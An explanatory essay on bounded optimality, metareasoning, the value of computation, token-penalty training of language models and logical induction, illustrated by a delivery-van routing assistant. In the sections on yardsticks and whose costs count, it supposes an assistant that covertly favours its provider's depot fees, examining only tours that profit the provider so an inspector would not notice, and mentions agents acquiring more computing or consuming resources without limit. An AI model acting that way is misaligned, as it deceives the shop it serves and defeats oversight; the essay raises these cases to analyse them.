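A program is boundedly optimal only relative to a set of environments and their probabilities, which somebody has to choose. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, considers bounded optimality the right goal for designing agents but sees no obvious criterion for choosing the problems.

The choice can change which program is better. Suppose that checking for closed bridges takes one of the van assistant's ten seconds, and that using this second for planning instead would shorten the tour by two minutes. Driving to a closed bridge delays the van by an hour, so checking is worthwhile if a closure would catch the van on more than one morning in thirty. The better program therefore never checks if the designer expects this on one morning in a hundred, but always checks if the designer expects it on one in ten. When the van arrives at a closed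 bridge, the shop cannot tell from the failure alone whether the program was a poor one.

Das's answer is to test agents on problems that are as realistic as possible, ideally the ones they would face in deployment. This at least rules out problems the developer made up that make the agent look good. It helps less with rare events, which may not appear in any test of reasonable length, and with mornings unlike any so far.

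He also points out that a general-purpose agent must divide its resources among many tasks, so the best program overall may not be the best for any single task. If the shop's assistant also answers the telephone and orders stock, its tours may be mediocre because it needs resources to do everything else well.

### The work of finding the best program

Under bounded optimality, the agent no longer has to do an impossible calculation, but the designer has to find the best program among an enormous number of candidates. Das writes that this shifts the burden of rationality to the designer without removing it.

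Finding the best sequence takes some work even for Russell and Subramanian's simple programs. With 40 networks there are about a trillion sequences, after discarding those in which a worse network follows a better one. They avoid checking them all by filling in a table of the best sequences ending with each network at each moment. The number of steps grows with $n^2 L$, where $n$ is the number of procedures and $L$ is their total running time. For the 40 networks, this is roughly 1.3 million. But $L$ can be huge if the run times are long or very finely measured. Russell and Subramanian cite a result by John Binder that, for arbitrary deadline distributions, any method that looks up the probabilities one at a time needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for richer kinds of program.

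The designer is better placed than the agent to find the best program, because the designer may have months for a problem that the agent would have to solve in seconds, and only needs to solve it once. An approximate solution may also be good enough. Russell and Subramanian proved that if an agent has to learn its procedures from examples, the resulting program is, with high probability, at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ worse than the best one. Here $\epsilon$ is how far a learned procedure can fall short of the best procedure with the same run time, and $\epsilon_q$ is the possible error in estimating its quality. If these are 0.02 and 0.01, this bound is 0.04. Where no such theorem is available, Das recommends using the best program anyone has found so far.

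That is sensible engineering, but it weakens bounded optimality as a test. We can show that an assistant falls short by finding one better program that runs on the same machine, but for most interesting machines nobody can show that no better program exists.

### Bounds that the agent can change

The definition takes the machine $M$ as given. The cognitive scientists Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, object that agents can alter some of their own limits. People who practice two tasks together, for instance, can learn to represent them separately in the brain and so do both at once. Musslick and Masís write the limits at the next moment as

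$$B_{t+1} = L(c_t, B_t, E)$$

where $B_t$ stands for the present limits, $c_t$ for the mental operations the agent performs now, $E$ for its environments, and $L$ for the effect of learning. An agent then has to weigh the reward it could earn now against practice that would make it more capable later.

Much of this fits into Russell and Subramanian's framework. Their programs have an internal state that carries over from one step to the next, so the van's assistant could store driving times there on Monday to plan faster on Tuesday. The machine stays the same, and the program's score over the whole week includes the benefit. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly separates a fixed system from a changing store of programs, learned parameters, data and unfinished computations. It counts choosing computations as part of the agent's work.

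This division works less well when the agent can rent a second processor or persuade its owner to buy one. Defining $M$ to include everything the agent might acquire would make "the best program its machine can run" cover programs that are good at acquiring machines, which a shop asking for a delivery route doesn't want. Russell and Subramanian left open the question of learning inside the agent. They noted that an agent with too small a program might have no stable best configuration and would have to keep rewriting itself.

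Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), abandon the separate machine altogether. In Russell and Subramanian's model nothing in the environment can slow the machine down, alter the program or switch it off. Orseau and Ring instead let the environment compute the agent, so that the agent is just a part of the world whose initial contents a programmer chooses. They define its value by

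$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[ \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, $\pi_{<t}$ is its history before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is its history through step $t$. The environment $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next content, $u$ is the utility of the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among programs up to some maximum length. The formula needs no time limit because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

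One of their illustrations is a pattern of cells on a grid, where simple rules update every cell at each step. The utility is 1 for as long as a part of the pattern called the "heart" survives. Other moving patterns can destroy the heart, so a good initial pattern has to avoid them. Any computation it does to avoid them happens through the same rules that update the rest of the grid.

This is a better model of an agent that others can edit or that can tamper with its own hardware, but it is much harder to use because $\rho$ has to describe the whole world, including the computer. Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow AI their framework may be a step back from Russell's, because it no longer separates the agent's actions from the world's responses. The van's assistant is narrow AI on a computer that nobody is attacking, so the older definition suits it better.

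### A yardstick outside the agent

Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and a program may represent it but doesn't have to. They treat decision procedures as black boxes with a run time and a quality, and their theorems hold whatever happens inside them. Orseau and Ring likewise note that the utility function determines which program is best but need not appear in that program. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* argues that rationality is best seen as a property of the relationship between an agent and a designer.

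The designer can use the principal's utility $U_H$ as this measure. A boundedly optimal program then serves the principal as well as its machine allows, on average over the chosen environments. A real machine can meet this standard, unlike the one set by the expected-utility formula.

But a high score on the shop's yardstick does not show what a program is aiming at, or whether it aims at anything. Suppose the developer's depot is the most convenient one on every morning in the set. The best program might always reload there and use its ten seconds to order the deliveries. Another program might look up which depot pays its developer the highest fee, reload there, and order the deliveries the same way. If the lookup is quick enough to leave the tours unchanged, the two programs tie for first. A third program might carefully compare all four depots for the shop's benefit and run out of time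 before finding a good tour. It scores lower than the program that follows the fee, even though on Christiano's definition it may well be the one that is trying to do what the shop wants.

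## Deciding what to compute, and by whose utility

The program that compared all four depots for the shop's benefit did badly because it spent its ten seconds on the wrong comparisons. A better program would have judged which comparisons were worth making and when to stop and hand over a tour. Reasoning about which computations to perform and when to act is called *metareasoning*. The theory of metareasoning treats each computation as an action and weighs its benefit against the time it uses. How much that time matters depends on whose interests are counted, and the shop may value a second of computation differently from the company that pays for the computer.

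### The value of a computation

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when Matheson applied the economics of buying information to the analysis of decisions and I. J. Good independently suggested using it to control a chess program's search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed it into a general theory, which they published as *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Its central quantity is the *value of computation*, the expected gain in the quality of a decision from a further computation, minus the cost of that computation. In its simplest form it is

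$$\text{VOC}(c, b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a') \mid b'] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b]\Big] - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here $b$ stands for the agent's current beliefs, $c$ for a computation, and $b'$ for the beliefs the agent might hold after performing it. The first term in the brackets is the expected utility of the action the agent would choose after the computation, and the second is the expected utility of the action it would choose now. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{b'}$ averages the difference over the computation's possible results. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

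Suppose the van's assistant has narrowed its choice to two tours. The first takes 80 minutes. The second is equally likely to take any time from 76 to 92 minutes, and one more calculation would reveal how long. Since the second tour takes 84 minutes on average, the assistant should choose the first if it has to act now. If it does the calculation, it will switch whenever the second tour turns out to take less than 80 minutes. The probability of this is 4/16 = 0.25, and switching then saves 2 minutes on average, so the expected saving is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 minutes. The calculation is worth doing only if it delays the van by less than half a minute.

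Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, call a figure like this 0.5 the *expected value of perfect computation*, meaning what the agent would gain if it could finish the calculation instantly and without using any resources. The gain comes entirely from the chance that the result changes the decision. If the second tour could take anywhere from 82 to 150 minutes, the assistant would be much less certain of its length, but calculating it would be useless because the assistant would choose the first tour in any case.

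### Thinking more than one step ahead

The formula above values a computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call this the single-step assumption. They used it in a program for the board game Othello that always took the search step with the highest estimated utility. The program soundly beat an opponent that used alpha-beta search, a standard method for such games, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way. But Russell and Wefald also showed that the assumption does not hold in general.

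The van example shows why. Suppose the second tour still takes 84 minutes on average, but the uncertainty now comes from two stretches of road, each equally likely to be four minutes faster or slower than usual. Checking a stretch counts as a loss of 0.1 minutes. After one check, the assistant will expect the second tour to take either 80 or 88 minutes. Neither is better than the first tour's 80 minutes, so a single check cannot save any time, and an agent that looks only one step ahead never checks either stretch.

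However, if the first stretch is fast, the second tour will take either 76 or 84 minutes. Finding out which of the two it is saves 2 minutes on average. The table gives the assistant's expected net saving, in minutes, from stopping and from checking, compared with taking the first tour.

| What the assistant has found | Stop now | Check another stretch, then continue as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
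| Nothing yet | 0 | **0.85** |
| One fast stretch | 0 | **1.9** |
| One slow stretch | **0** | −0.1 |
| Two fast stretches | **4** | nothing left to check |

The figures come from working backwards. After one fast stretch, another check is worth 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 minutes. After one slow stretch, the second tour will take at least 84 minutes, so another check would waste 0.1 minutes. The first check is therefore worth 0.5 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 0.85 minutes.

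Hay and colleagues turn this procedure into a Markov decision process, the planning model of states, actions and rewards that researchers also use for acting in the world. In their version the states are the results the agent has computed so far. At each state the agent either performs another computation, which costs $c$, or stops and takes the option that looks best. A policy $\pi$ for thinking then has the value

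$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN \;\Big|\; S_0 = s\Big]$$

where $s$ is the starting state, $N$ is the number of computations before the agent stops, $S_N$ is the state it has reached by then, and $\mu_i(S_N)$ is the expected utility of option $i$ given those results. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the agent's beliefs as the states and defines the value of a computation accordingly, as the improvement from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. By this definition the first check is worth 0.85 minutes, while the single-step formula gives −0.1.

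Hay and colleagues proved that the single-step error always goes in the same direction. Whenever an agent that looks one step ahead would go on computing, the optimal agent would too, so the one-step agent can only stop too early. They also showed that the optimal agent's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Knowing both stretches would save one minute on average, so at 0.1 minutes per check this limit is ten. (It is a loose limit here, because there are only two stretches to check and the best policy checks 1.5 of them on average.)

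An agent can compute much more than it does on average. In another of their examples, one option succeeds half the time, and a second is equally likely to have a success rate of one-third or two-thirds. If simulating the second option reduces utility by a small enough amount, the agent should continue at least until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. But successes and failures may keep canceling out, and each time they do, the agent has the same reason to continue as it had at the start. It can therefore lose more utility through computing than the decision was worth, without having made a mistake at any point.

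In some problems, an optimal agent runs only a limited number of simulations. If one option has a known success rate and the other is equally likely to have any rate from 0 to 1, the limit is $1/(4c) - 3$, where $c$ is the utility lost per simulation as a fraction of the value of one success. When $c = 0.01$, the agent runs at most 22 simulations.

The best computation also depends on the agent's other options. Hay and colleagues describe two uncertain options, one worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the other worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with even odds. Looking into either lowers the agent's utility by 0.2. If there is also a safe option worth 0, the agent should start by looking into the first uncertain option, but if the safe option is worth 1, it should start with the second. No rule that scores each computation without regard to the other options can get both cases right.

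Hay and colleagues also criticize many game-playing programs for choosing which moves to simulate with methods designed for *bandit problems*, in which every trial is a real action with real consequences. Sending the van down a bad road to time it would waste the driver's morning, but simulating a bad road takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit methods therefore explore unpromising options too little, and they have no rule for when to stop exploring. Hay and colleagues' own rules, which approximate the value of computation, did better in simple one-off decisions and in Go.

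### Stopping the regress

Filling in the table took some arithmetic, which the assistant would have to do within the same ten seconds. It could first work out whether the arithmetic is worth the time, but that is a computation too, and deciding whether to do it would take another, and so on without end.

Adding another level of reasoning, to decide whether a calculation is worth doing, often gains little. Suppose that a calculation takes 0.1 minutes every morning, and saves an average of 0.5 minutes on half of all mornings and nothing on the rest. An assistant that always calculates gains an average of 0.15 minutes a morning. If it could instantly tell the two kinds of morning apart and calculated only when it helped, it would gain 0.2 minutes. Telling them apart therefore gains at most 0.05 minutes a morning, which is half the time the calculation takes.

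Designers usually solve this problem by choosing a rule for the top level in advance, which the agent follows without evaluating whether doing so is worthwhile. The single-step formula is one such rule, and a fixed limit on how many moves a chess program looks ahead is a cruder one. Horvitz acknowledged that a decision about what to compute might depend on reasoning at any level above it. He suggested that a designer could cap the share of resources an agent spends on metareasoning and do some of the analysis before the agent runs.

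Russell and Subramanian apply the standard of bounded optimality to the whole program rather than to single decisions. A crude rule that is slightly wrong in most decisions can therefore still belong to the best program if a more accurate rule would take too long to apply.

Whoever writes the top-level rule also decides, explicitly or not, what a second of thinking costs.

### Whose costs count

Horvitz divides the value of computing into two parts. The *object-related value* is the expected utility of the best action available to whoever relies on the computation. The *inference-related value* covers the drawbacks of the computing itself. More computation is worthwhile if it increases the object-related value by more than it adds to the drawbacks. In his examples, the drawbacks fall on the user, a physician who loses by waiting for a recommendation or cannot understand the machine's reasons.

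In the intensive-care example of Horvitz and colleagues, the patient bears the consequences of the time an automated assistant spends thinking. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing, and the assistant has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If her lungs are failing, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If they aren't, a needless ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of fatal pneumonia. Suppose prompt ventilation benefits a patient who needs it by 9 points and harms a patient who doesn't by 1 point. The assistant should then recommend it when the probability of respiratory failure is above 10%. If further thinking reduces the benefit from 9 points to 4, the threshold rises to 20%.

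Delay directly changes the patient's outcome, by an amount that depends on her condition. The van's problem is simpler because we can subtract a fixed cost from the expected saving. *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (2013) calls problems like the van's separable. But a separate cost is easier to replace with someone else's.

In the earlier choice between the 80-minute tour and the tour that might take anything from 76 to 92 minutes, the shop considers waiting for the calculation as bad as 0.1 minutes of driving. The *provider*, the company that runs the assistant, pays for the computer, and its bill is equivalent to 0.8 minutes. If the shop's delay counts, the calculation is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 minutes and the assistant should do it. If the provider's bill counts instead, the value is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 minutes, and the assistant should stop.

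If the assistant stops thinking, the van has a 25% chance of taking a longer tour than necessary. The assistant had sensible probabilities, calculated the value of thinking correctly and chose the best tour it knew about. The shop still gets worse service, because the assistant weighed a cost that the shop doesn't bear.

Counting only the principal's utility, minus the costs the principal bears, seems closest to Christiano's definition of alignment, because the assistant aims to do what the shop wants. The assistant would then use 0.8 minutes' worth of someone else's computing to gain 0.4 minutes for the shop. It would run any calculation worth more than 0.1 minutes to the shop, however large the bill. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of AI agents already in use. He attributes it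 partly to operating systems, which can limit a program's resources from outside but cannot relate what the program consumes to the value of its goal.

This answer also depends on the contract. If the provider passes its bill on to the shop, the shop's cost becomes 0.9 minutes, and an assistant that cares only about the shop should stop.

Suppose instead that the provider's utility sets the cost of thinking, while the shop's utility still decides between tours. If the provider's computing bill can influence what the assistant thinks about, it is hard to see why the provider's depot fees should not. The assistant might examine only tours that reload at the provider's depot, because the provider profits from those, and then pick the shortest of them. That choice would serve the shop as well as any of the examined tours could, so an inspector who checked only the final choice between them would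 not notice that the assistant had ignored other tours for the provider's benefit.

The shop and the provider could also agree in advance on how much weight the assistant gives the provider's bill. If it counts a fraction $\lambda$ of the bill, it should calculate when 0.1 + 0.8$\lambda$ is less than 0.5, which means when $\lambda$ is below one half. The shop might even accept full weight for the bill in exchange for a discount. Skipping the calculation loses the shop 0.4 minutes and saves the provider 0.8, so a discount worth between 0.4 and 0.8 minutes leaves both better off. A shop that knowingly chose the cheaper service has no grounds for complaint when the assistant stops early. Settings that let a user choose a model's effort level are a rough version of such an agreement.

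### Approving of each step of thought

Christiano has suggested a different arrangement. An *approval-directed* agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. He proposes that the agent could make its internal decisions the same way, performing a calculation because the overseer would approve of performing it, rather than because it might help the agent obtain approval later. He hopes that such an agent would not search for actions that the overseer rates highly by mistake, because the overseer would not approve of the search. By the same reasoning, the van's assistant would not restrict its attention to the provider's depot unless the shop would approve of that.

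The shop can't rate 10,000 simulated tours, so the assistant has to predict most of the ratings, which takes computation. Christiano accepts that approval makes no sense for the lowest-level decisions. A program moves a number from one part of memory to another because that is its next instruction, and checking whether anyone would approve would itself require moving numbers. Approval therefore faces the same regress as any other form of metareasoning, and also ends in fixed rules.

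The ratings must also reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the shop gives a rating of 1 to whichever choice turns out better in hindsight and 0 to the other. The calculation about the second tour finds a faster route only one time in four, so calculating has an expected rating of 0.25 and stopping has 0.75. The assistant would stop, even though the calculation is worth five times what it costs the shop. Christiano similarly warns about an agent that drives over a bridge with a 1% chance of collapse because crossing is the action most likely to be best.

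Some recent work trains AI systems partly on human approval of their actions. In an interview for AXRP (2025), David Lindner described MONA, a method that rewards a system at each step for its immediate results and for how sensible humans judge the action to be in the long term. This approval would encourage the van's assistant to propose sensible tours, but it doesn't directly penalize the computation used to plan them.

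### Effort the principal cannot see

An agreement about how much the assistant should think is of limited use if the shop sees only the tour. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) analyzes a model in which an agent chooses an amount of effort $a$, and this effort and luck $\theta$ determine a payoff $x(a, \theta)$. The agent's utility is $U(w) - V(a)$, where $w$ is its pay and $V(a)$ is the burden of the effort. The principal sees the payoff but not the effort, so pay can depend only on the payoff.

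Holmstrom proves that, under fairly general conditions, the best contract of this kind is strictly worse than the best contract that would be possible if the principal could observe effort. The first contract rewards or punishes the agent according to how strongly the payoff indicates that the agent did or did not make the effort. This also makes the agent's pay depend on luck, which a risk-averse agent dislikes. In one of his examples, the agent repairs the principal's machine, and more effort makes it run longer on average before it breaks down. For the same weight on the agent's interests, the best contract based on running time alone produces half as much effort as the best contract with observable effort.

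In the van example, the provider is the agent in Holmstrom's sense and the computing bill is its burden. The shop learns very little from one tour, because an assistant that does the calculation still recommends the 80-minute tour three times out of four, and an assistant that skips it recommends that tour every time. Over twenty such mornings, an assistant that does the calculation has only about a 0.3% chance of recommending the 80-minute tour every time, so a shop that knew the odds and saw that result would have good reason to be suspicious. But it could not tell from the tours whether the provider had set too high a price on thinking or the assistant's program was faulty.

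Holmstrom also shows that even imperfect additional information about effort can make both parties better off. A record of how much computing the assistant did would therefore be useful, although a program can run up a large total with pointless calculations. The result depends on the agent's aversion to risk. A provider with so many customers that luck averages out could compensate each shop for every minute lost. It would then skip the calculation, because the expected compensation of 0.5 minutes is less than the bill of 0.8.

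### How training sets the price in language models

Language models can write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each *token* of this reasoning, a word or piece of a word, takes time and computing power to produce. Developers can influence the length of the reasoning by penalizing the model for each token during training.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based such a charge on the value of computation. They reward a chain of thought $z$ by

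$$R(x, y, z) = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to that answer with or without the chain of thought. The difference between the logarithms measures how much the reasoning helped. $l(z)$ is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token.

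In each round of training, the model writes four chains of thought for every question and is then trained to produce more like those whose reward is above the average of the four. De Sabbata and colleagues ran five rounds on two of Meta's Llama models, with 4,096 questions on school science, common sense, mathematics and logic. They compared the results with those of the untrained models, which saw a few worked examples with each question, and with those of STaR, an earlier method that also trains a model on its own reasoning but keeps every chain that leads to a correct answer, whatever its length.

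| Model | Method | Rescaled accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Worked examples only | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Rational metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Worked examples only | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Rational metareasoning | 63.5% | 146 |

The penalty reduced the number of tokens by 23% and 32% compared with STaR. Accuracy was slightly higher for both models, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so it is safer to conclude only that accuracy did not fall. On a test of general knowledge, the smaller model scored 29.5% against 27.0% for STaR, and the larger one 36.4% against 40.2%, while using 36% and 28% fewer tokens. Those intervals also overlap, though the larger model's lower score suggests that some of the omitted reasoning may have been useful.

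A model could save tokens by reasoning less about every question, which would be poor metareasoning. De Sabbata and colleagues therefore separated the questions that the untrained model could answer without reasoning from those it could not. With their method, the smaller model used 72 tokens on the easy questions and 145 on the hard ones, about 50% fewer on the easy ones, compared with 34% fewer under STaR. The larger model used 36% fewer tokens on the easy questions under both methods, up from 23.5% fewer before training. Penalizing token use made the larger model's reasoning shorter than STaR did, but no better adapted to difficulty.

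The reward also differs from the value of computation. An agent that follows the theory stops when no further computation has a positive value. The training method compares four chains of thought with one another, so it can reinforce the best of them even if answering immediately would have earned a higher reward. It trains the model to favor reasoning that takes less computation, among the kinds it already produces.

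De Sabbata and colleagues set $\gamma$ at 0.1 to bring penalties and benefits onto a similar scale, and report that small changes made little difference. Taken literally, with natural logarithms, this value means 20 extra tokens are worthwhile only if they make the correct answer about 7.4 times as likely. The value isn't based on an estimate of how much users dislike waiting or what a provider pays for electricity.

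Other developers penalize length more directly. De Sabbata and colleagues cite 2025 work by Arora and Zanette that adds a length penalty to the reward for correct answers, which shortens the reasoning of models that already think at length about mathematics. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.001, then 100 more tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by at least ten percentage points to be worth generating. A developer can set the penalty by asking users what their time is worth or by looking at its own computing bill.

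Either way, a uniform token penalty does not depend on what the answer is for. Ten percentage points of accuracy are worth far more to a physician with a patient struggling to breathe than to someone settling a bet, but both rewards penalize each token equally for the two users. Training on these rewards gives a model little incentive to think longer for the physician unless the question also looks harder. Because the penalty affects the model only through training, the physician cannot look it up, and cannot tell from a short answer whether the question was easy or the developer had set a high penalty.

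## Beliefs of an agent that has not worked out what its knowledge implies

However heavily an agent weighs the time and computation that thinking takes, at some point it stops and acts on what it has worked out so far. Its beliefs then usually leave out some of what its information implies, like the van assistant's beliefs about the closed bridge. Expected utility requires probabilities, but ordinary probability theory describes only agents that already believe everything their beliefs imply. Philosophers call this idealization *logical omniscience*.

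### A promise the assistant should not make

Suppose a customer wants the shop to promise that tomorrow's round will take less than 75 minutes, and the assistant has ten seconds to answer. A much faster computer will find the shortest tour overnight, so the shop will keep the promise if a tour under 75 minutes exists and break it otherwise. The shop gains 50 if it keeps the promise, loses 100 if it breaks it, and gets 0 if it declines to make one.

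The assistant has every driving time it needs, and in this example the times never vary. They determine whether such a tour exists, just as two numbers determine their product. But after ten seconds, the assistant has neither found a tour that short nor ruled one out. In its records, 60% of mornings with similar addresses allowed one, so it gives the claim a *credence*, or degree of belief, of 0.6. The expected value of promising is then 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, so the assistant should decline. It should promise only if its credence is above two-thirds. If the faster computer finds a 73-minute tour that night, the shop has missed a gain of 50, but declining was still the right decision given the assistant's credence at the time.

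Standard probability theory does not allow this calculation. Whenever a claim $A$ implies a claim $B$, its laws require

$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) \ge P(A)$$

Let $A$ be the list of driving times and $B$ the claim that a tour under 75 minutes exists. If $B$ is true, $A$ implies it, so the assistant, being certain of $A$, must also be certain of $B$. If $B$ is false, $A$ implies that too, so the assistant must give $B$ a credence of 0. Promising is therefore worth either 50 or −100, and the theory gives the assistant no way to decide except to find out whether $B$ is true.

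*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a purely mathematical example. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. A perfect Bayesian, whose beliefs obey the laws of probability exactly, must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The paper calls uncertainty about the digit *logical uncertainty*. An agent can resolve it by thinking harder, without any new observation, which is impossible for *empirical uncertainty*, such as not knowing how an unseen coin landed.

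Logical omniscience is a simplifying assumption that can lead to a contradiction. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two options. One pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the certain option in this same situation, and 0 if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent knows what it will pick. If it will pick the certain 1/2, the other option is worth 1, so it should pick that instead. If it will pick the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should take the 1/2. No agent can both know its choice here in advance and choose correctly. The example is artificial, but similar trouble can arise whenever agents predict one another, for instance if a rival shop runs a copy of the assistant to find out what it will do.

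### Prices for unproved claims

An obvious fix is to apply the laws of probability only to implications the agent has already proved. Garrabrant and colleagues find methods of this kind in work by Ian Hacking (1967) and Paul Christiano (2014), and trace recognition of the problem to I. J. Good in 1950. Under this approach, the assistant may expect the bridge tour to succeed until it works out that the bridge will be closed to the van, and must then drop its credence to zero.

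This permits a credence of 0.6 in the short tour, but also 0.99 or 0.01. Whether the assistant should promise or decline depends on that number, so if it could pick any unrefuted credence, it could justify either answer. A useful theory also has to specify which credences are reasonable before the assistant has a proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues collect conditions that other writers have proposed. If an agent knows that two claims exclude each other, its credences in them should add up to at most 1, even before it can tell whether either is true. Where it knows nothing more specific, its credence in a claim should match the rate at which similar claims have turned out true, as the assistant's 60% did. It should not be certain of a mathematical claim without a proof. The credences should also be computable, and those in one otherwise attractive proposal from 2013 are not.

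Their own theory, *logical induction*, derives versions of many such conditions from one requirement, which they explain using an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical claim has a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's credence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so a credence of 0.6 means a price of 60 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. *Traders* are buying and selling strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time.

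A trader exploits the market if the set of values

$$\{\, W(T_1 + \dots + T_n) : n \ge 1,\ W \in \text{PC}(D_n) \,\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. Here $T_i$ is the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, including the cash, and $D_n$ is the set of theorems proved by day $n$. $\text{PC}(D_n)$ contains every way of labeling claims true or false that simple propositional logic cannot yet rule out, and $W$ gives the value of the trader's holdings under one such labeling. An exploiting trader thus risks only a limited loss and can make unlimited gains. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

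Suppose an agent prices "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for every $n$, where a share pays $1 if the claim is true. A trader can sell one share, wait until the theorem-prover settles the digit, and then sell the next. If about one digit in ten is a 7, after a thousand digits the trader has taken in $150 and paid out about $100. Its profits keep growing, though it never computes a digit itself. To avoid exploitation, the agent has to move its price towards 10 cents.

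This resembles Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's argument for ordinary probability theory. They argued that rational credences should rule out any *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it. A bookmaker could make a Dutch book against the assistant's credence of 0.6, but would first have to find out whether the short tour exists. Logical induction protects the agent only from bookmakers whose calculations are reasonably fast.

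The main result in *Logical Induction* is an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It gives each trader a limited budget, merges the traders into a single firm, and searches each day for prices at which the firm can make almost no profit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting credences become fully consistent in the limit. They also prove that the agent learns patterns in mathematical truths that a program can write down in polynomial time, often long before it could check the individual cases. For example, if a program only ever outputs numbers from 0 to 9, a logical inductor comes to expect this of runs it has no time to carry out. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, as an agent should when its future beliefs result from further thought.

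These guarantees hold in the long run, so they don't determine what the assistant should believe about tomorrow's tour. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. An assistant could therefore put 99% on a short tour every morning for a million days, about 2,700 years, and still satisfy the criterion if it improved afterwards. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that it doesn't make decisions or "think about what to think about". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and provides no usable estimate of how much computation a given task will need.

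*ARCHES* also questions whether a theory of limited reasoning should be built on ordinary probabilities at all. Obeying the laws of probability takes computation, so we can't expect estimates made with limited computation to obey them. Good had called such estimates "dynamic probabilities" because they change as the agent thinks. The calculation that gave −10 uses one of them. Its probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are consistent with each other, since they add up to 1, but they conflict with the assistant's certainty about the driving times.

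### Learning which promises to make

Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar idea directly to decisions. Their agent faces a long series of choices. For each one, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get, from 0 to 1, then sees the actual reward. Only the reward from the present choice counts. The agent considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which specifies an option to choose and the reward to expect from it. The set might contain every hypothesis that a program can compute within some time limit.

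A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to satisfy two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent needs evidence for rejecting it. The agent gathers this evidence by sometimes doing what the hypothesis recommends and keeping a record,

$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

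where $M$ is the set of tests, $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $h_t$ is the reward the hypothesis promised. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this total falls without limit.

The main example is a choice between a bet on the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π and a sure payment of 0.6. Standard theory recommends computing the digit, which is probably infeasible. The sensible choice is the sure payment, since the digit seems as likely to be 0 as 1.

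The shop's promise has the same structure if a customer asks for a promise every morning. To fit the range from 0 to 1, we can add 100 to each reward and divide by 150, so that a broken promise earns 0, declining earns 0.667 and a kept promise earns 1. If tours under 75 minutes exist on 60% of mornings and the assistant can't predict which mornings, promising earns 0.6 on average.

One hypothesis is "always decline and expect 0.667". It is never wrong, so its record stays at zero and the assistant can't reject it forever. The assistant's estimates must eventually reach at least 0.667, and since it may not overestimate, it must earn at least that much on average. A rival hypothesis is "always promise and expect 0.7". The assistant has to test it by making some promises, but these earn 0.1 less than predicted on average, so the hypothesis's record keeps falling and the assistant can keep rejecting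 it. The tests never end, but they must become rare enough not to lower the assistant's average, so it learns to decline on nearly every morning.

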